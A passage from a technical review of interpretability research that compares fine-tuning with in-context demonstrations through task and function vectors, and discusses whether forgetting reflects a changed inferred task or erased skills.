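The count of 89 comes from another language model's reading of the editors' explanations, so the researchers also inspected the weights in 87 finished runs. In 32, they found a unit of this kind, and in 17 more the editor had kept the existing detectors and changed only what the units add. In these two groups, the shift the edit caused had a median cosine similarity of 0.96 with the measured task vector. In 95 of the 138 runs, the editor used the term "task vector" or "function vector" without prompting, so the editors didn't discover the method independently.

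These edits show that a task vector stored in the weights can replace demonstrations on several tasks. They aren't evidence that gradient descent stores the same vector, because researchers inserted it deliberately.

The edits also failed under other wordings. When the prompt used "Q:" and "A:", accuracy fell to between 13 and 31 per cent, depending on the editor, while the original model scored 89 per cent with demonstrations in that wording. The edits failed because the detector responds to the format rather than the task. Skianis and Likas checked the largest units in working edits. Ordinary text typically didn't activate them, but prompts for the other five tasks activated them about two thirds as strongly as prompts for the intended task (a median of 4.0 against 6.1). A model edited for antonyms would therefore tend to give the opposite of almost anything in the "Input: … Output:" format.

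The instructions explain much of this, because the editors knew that only one wording would count. When GPT-6 Astra knew that four wordings would count, its average over the four rose from 32 to 78 per cent. On five other wordings that it hadn't seen, it still reached only 21 per cent. Fine-tuned models reached 17 to 30 per cent on those five, while demonstrations gave 80 per cent.

We should expect this in Bayesian terms. A prompt such as "big =" doesn't specify a task, so a fine-tuned model can infer the task only from the format. Fine-tuning on one format teaches the model that this format implies antonyms. Demonstrations provide evidence for the task in whatever format they use. The two methods therefore rely on different evidence, even if they lead to the same state.

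### Different measurements of the same question

The results of Mishra and colleagues conflict less with those of Skianis and Likas than the two studies' conclusions suggest. In both studies, fine-tuned and prompted models are more alike at the end of the network than in earlier layers. But the numbers aren't comparable, because the studies measured different things.

Mishra and colleagues compared the attention outputs themselves. With demonstrations in the prompt, these outputs include content from the example words, which a model given only the query can't reproduce. This lowers the cosine between the two methods' outputs even if the task information is identical. The part of the activations that comes from the unchanged base model raises the cosine. If this part is three times as long as each method's shift, the activations have a cosine of 0.9 even when the two shifts are at right angles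 to each other. Skianis and Likas removed this second distortion by subtracting the base model's state.

The measured similarity also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the cosine. Suppose that each method's effect on a query is a shared vector m plus another vector of the same length, which is at right angles to m and unrelated across queries and methods. Comparing the effects query by query gives a cosine of 0.5. Averaging each method's effects over 100 queries first shrinks the unrelated parts to about a tenth of their length and raises the cosine to 0.99. Mishra and colleagues averaged the cosines, whereas Skianis and Likas averaged the shifts and then took the cosine. Averaging first is better for finding a common task vector but worse for showing how much of the computation is shared.

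The studies also differ in their tasks and models. Task vectors suit single-word tasks, as their failures on text classification and numbers showed earlier. Skianis and Likas's gradient results on internal shifts all come from one small model that learned its tasks well from 16 examples. The studies leave open whether larger models would show more agreement in the middle layers on the same word tasks, as the result for Llama 3 70B might suggest.

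A plausible reading is that fine-tuning and demonstrations share part of their effect on the residual stream, but much of what happens in the middle layers differs. Similarity alone can't show that the fine-tuned model relies on the shared part to do the task. To test this, researchers would have to take the antonym direction from a prompted base model, remove it from a fine-tuned model while it answers, and check whether accuracy falls further than when they remove another task's direction. None of these three studies ran this test.

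### Forgetting as a change in the inferred task

Jiang and colleagues did intervene on fine-tuned models, but they were studying how the models lose old skills. They treat the function vector as θ, the variable for the task, and argue that forgetting comes mainly from a change in p(θ | x), the task the model infers, rather than in p(y | x, θ), its ability to carry out that task.

They fine-tuned four chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on sequences of tasks. After each task they tested the models on four general benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short text. After a sequence of text generation tasks, Llama 3 8B had lost an average of 10.7 points when tested without demonstrations and 16.3 points when tested with five.

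Performance on the old tasks fell as their function vectors moved away from their original directions. In the clearest case, HellaSwag during one training sequence, the similarity between the old and new vectors explained 87 per cent of the variation in the score (R² = 0.873). Some skills came back without any training on them. Llama 2 7B's score for counting objects fell to 67 per cent of its original value, then rose to 122 per cent two tasks later.

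The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation. Adding HellaSwag's original function vector to the fine-tuned model raised its score by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the function vector of the newly trained task also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. If the new task's vector interferes even when the prompt asks for an old task, fine-tuning has probably made the model infer the new task too readily. Of these experiments, the subtraction comes closest to the second half of the fifth test, in which blocking a state undoes an effect of training. But the effect it undoes is damage to another task, and the researchers didn't report whether subtracting the vector also removed the new skill.

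Jiang and colleagues then built a training method on this account. It adds two penalties to the usual objective. The first keeps the outputs of the function-vector heads close to their values before training on the new task. The second is a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the earlier model with the new task's function vector added:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}+v}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

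The model learns the new task partly by imitating what the old model does when the vector specifies the task. Compared with the same training without the penalties, the method raised Llama 2 7B's general scores by an average of 5.4 points without demonstrations and 17.5 points with them. Performance on the new tasks usually stayed about the same or improved.

This success is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because both penalties keep the new model close to the old one, and many methods that limit change also reduce forgetting. If protecting these heads reduced forgetting more than protecting equally influential heads that don't contribute to function vectors, that would be more specific evidence for the theory.

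### Whether the old function survives

The conclusion that old functions survive depends partly on whether the function vector is defined as θ. If it is, a changed vector means that the model infers a different θ. But fine-tuning could also change how the model encodes the same task, with later layers adapting to the new encoding. Or it could damage both the heads that form the vector and the layers that use it. A change in the vector alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

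Adding the original vector is a better test, because it works only if later layers can still use the vector. But an improvement doesn't show that the function is undamaged. In the two-task example, suppose the original model gives the antonym task a probability of 0.8 before any demonstration. After fine-tuning on something else, the probability of answering "small" to "big" falls from 0.68 to 0.32. The table shows three possible causes of this drop, assuming that the inserted vector makes the model certain of the antonym task.

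| Model | Probability of antonym task | Probability of opposite, given antonym task | "Small" without vector | "Small" with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Inference changed | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Function damaged | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The vector improves the answer in every row, so we have to distinguish the causes by whether the fine-tuned model does as well as the original model when both are given the vector. A gain of 7.3 points can't establish this by itself, and the figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the best result from five layers. The experiment shows that part of the old function survives and that the model wasn't using all of it, but it doesn't show that changes in p(y | x, θ) are unimportant.

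After training on classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without demonstrations and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. A score of 24.2 is about what guessing among the four endings would give. This complicates the account further, because the account implies that demonstrations should repair this kind of forgetting. In the table, a change in inference from 0.80 to 0.20 divides the odds on antonym by 16. Two demonstrations, each favouring antonym by 4 to 1, would restore the original odds, and five would bring the probability to 0.996.

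Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting in the mapping from demonstrations to θ. Such overfitting changes p(θ | prompt), but not in the way a new prior would for a Bayesian learner. Training seems to have damaged the model's ability to use the demonstrations as evidence.

### Hidden skills and erased ones

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, interpret similar measurements the opposite way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on translation and on judging whether one statement follows from another. For translation, the function vector had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the original, and only three of the ten most important heads were the same. For the second task, the similarity was 0.28 and only two heads were the same. In their account, forgetting happens when training overwrites the model's parameters and erases its skills.

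One of their results fits better with the skills being hidden than lost. After either kind of training, accuracy dropped to nearly zero on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. A model that had lost the knowledge but still picked an option would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer picked either option, perhaps because it was still performing the new task.

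Adila and colleagues avoided this loss by duplicating the MLP units and training only the copies. The function vectors stayed closer to the originals, with cosine similarities of 0.76 for translation and 0.95 for the other task. Only five of the ten heads were the same in each case, even though the model kept almost all of its original performance. A moderate change in the vector or its heads is therefore not a reliable sign of forgetting.

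In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether forgotten knowledge is hidden or erased. They studied facts instead of tasks and did not use function vectors. When they trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the recovered ones must have survived the collapse.

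Their explanation is that when all the new answers come from a group of words that the old facts don't use, early training pushes every state in the direction that favours that group. Adding the same vector to the states of all old facts changes their output scores by the same amounts, so wrong answers from the new group can overtake the right ones. The states still contain what distinguishes one old fact from another. In a small transformer trained on artificial biographies, subtracting the shared change in output scores removed the collapse entirely.

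In OLMo, Palit and colleagues removed the single direction with the largest effect from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Removing the largest-effect direction worked even when the new facts concerned real products and the old facts never recovered during training. A slow loss remained, which they attribute to changes specific to individual facts.

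Hidden and erased knowledge can thus occur in the same model, on different timescales. The common shift resembles a change of prior in that it adds the same amount to the log-odds between any two answers, regardless of the old fact. But it favours a group of answers rather than a task, so it doesn't require the model to infer a wrong θ. The same mechanism might explain why skills return during later training, as object counting did in Llama 2 7B, but nobody has tested this explanation there.

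### Learning to infer the task

The two factors are easier to separate in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, because the researchers controlled all the training data. They pretrained a two-layer transformer on facts about 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute, such as a landmark's country or the year it was built. The filler words between subject and attribute indicated the type. The model learned the facts, but it almost never answered correctly when the prompt was a bare list such as "Niagara Falls, Canada, Colosseum, Italy, Parthenon", because it couldn't infer from the examples that the next word should be a country.

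The researchers then fine-tuned the model on such lists, using only half of the subjects. Afterwards, it also answered correctly about the other half. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those subjects, so the model must have learned a new way to infer the attribute type and combined it with facts from pretraining. Here, training changed p(θ | x) and used the existing p(y | x, θ). This supports the separation more clearly than the forgetting experiments do.

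The states in the second layer clustered by attribute type, more tightly as the number of examples grew. Replacing a state with a mixture of the vectors for two types,

$$(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_{\text{new}},$$

moved the prediction towards the new type as β increased. The fine-tuned model therefore has a task state that affects its answers. A simplified one-layer version also shows how training could leave the facts alone. One attention head stores which attributes belong to each subject, and another selects the type. Starting from weights that the researchers constructed by hand, one or two gradient steps teach the second head to read the type from the examples, while the stored facts don't need to change.

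The fifth test concerns a model that answers without demonstrations, but here the model still sees them after fine-tuning, and training has taught it how to use them.

One result in the study hints that different kinds of evidence can share a representation. When the filler words distinguished the attribute types more clearly during pretraining, the vectors inferred from bare lists were also further apart after fine-tuning, and a smaller β was enough to change the answer. We would expect this if fine-tuning connected the examples to an existing representation of the types. Swapping the state produced by the filler words with the state produced by a list would test this directly.
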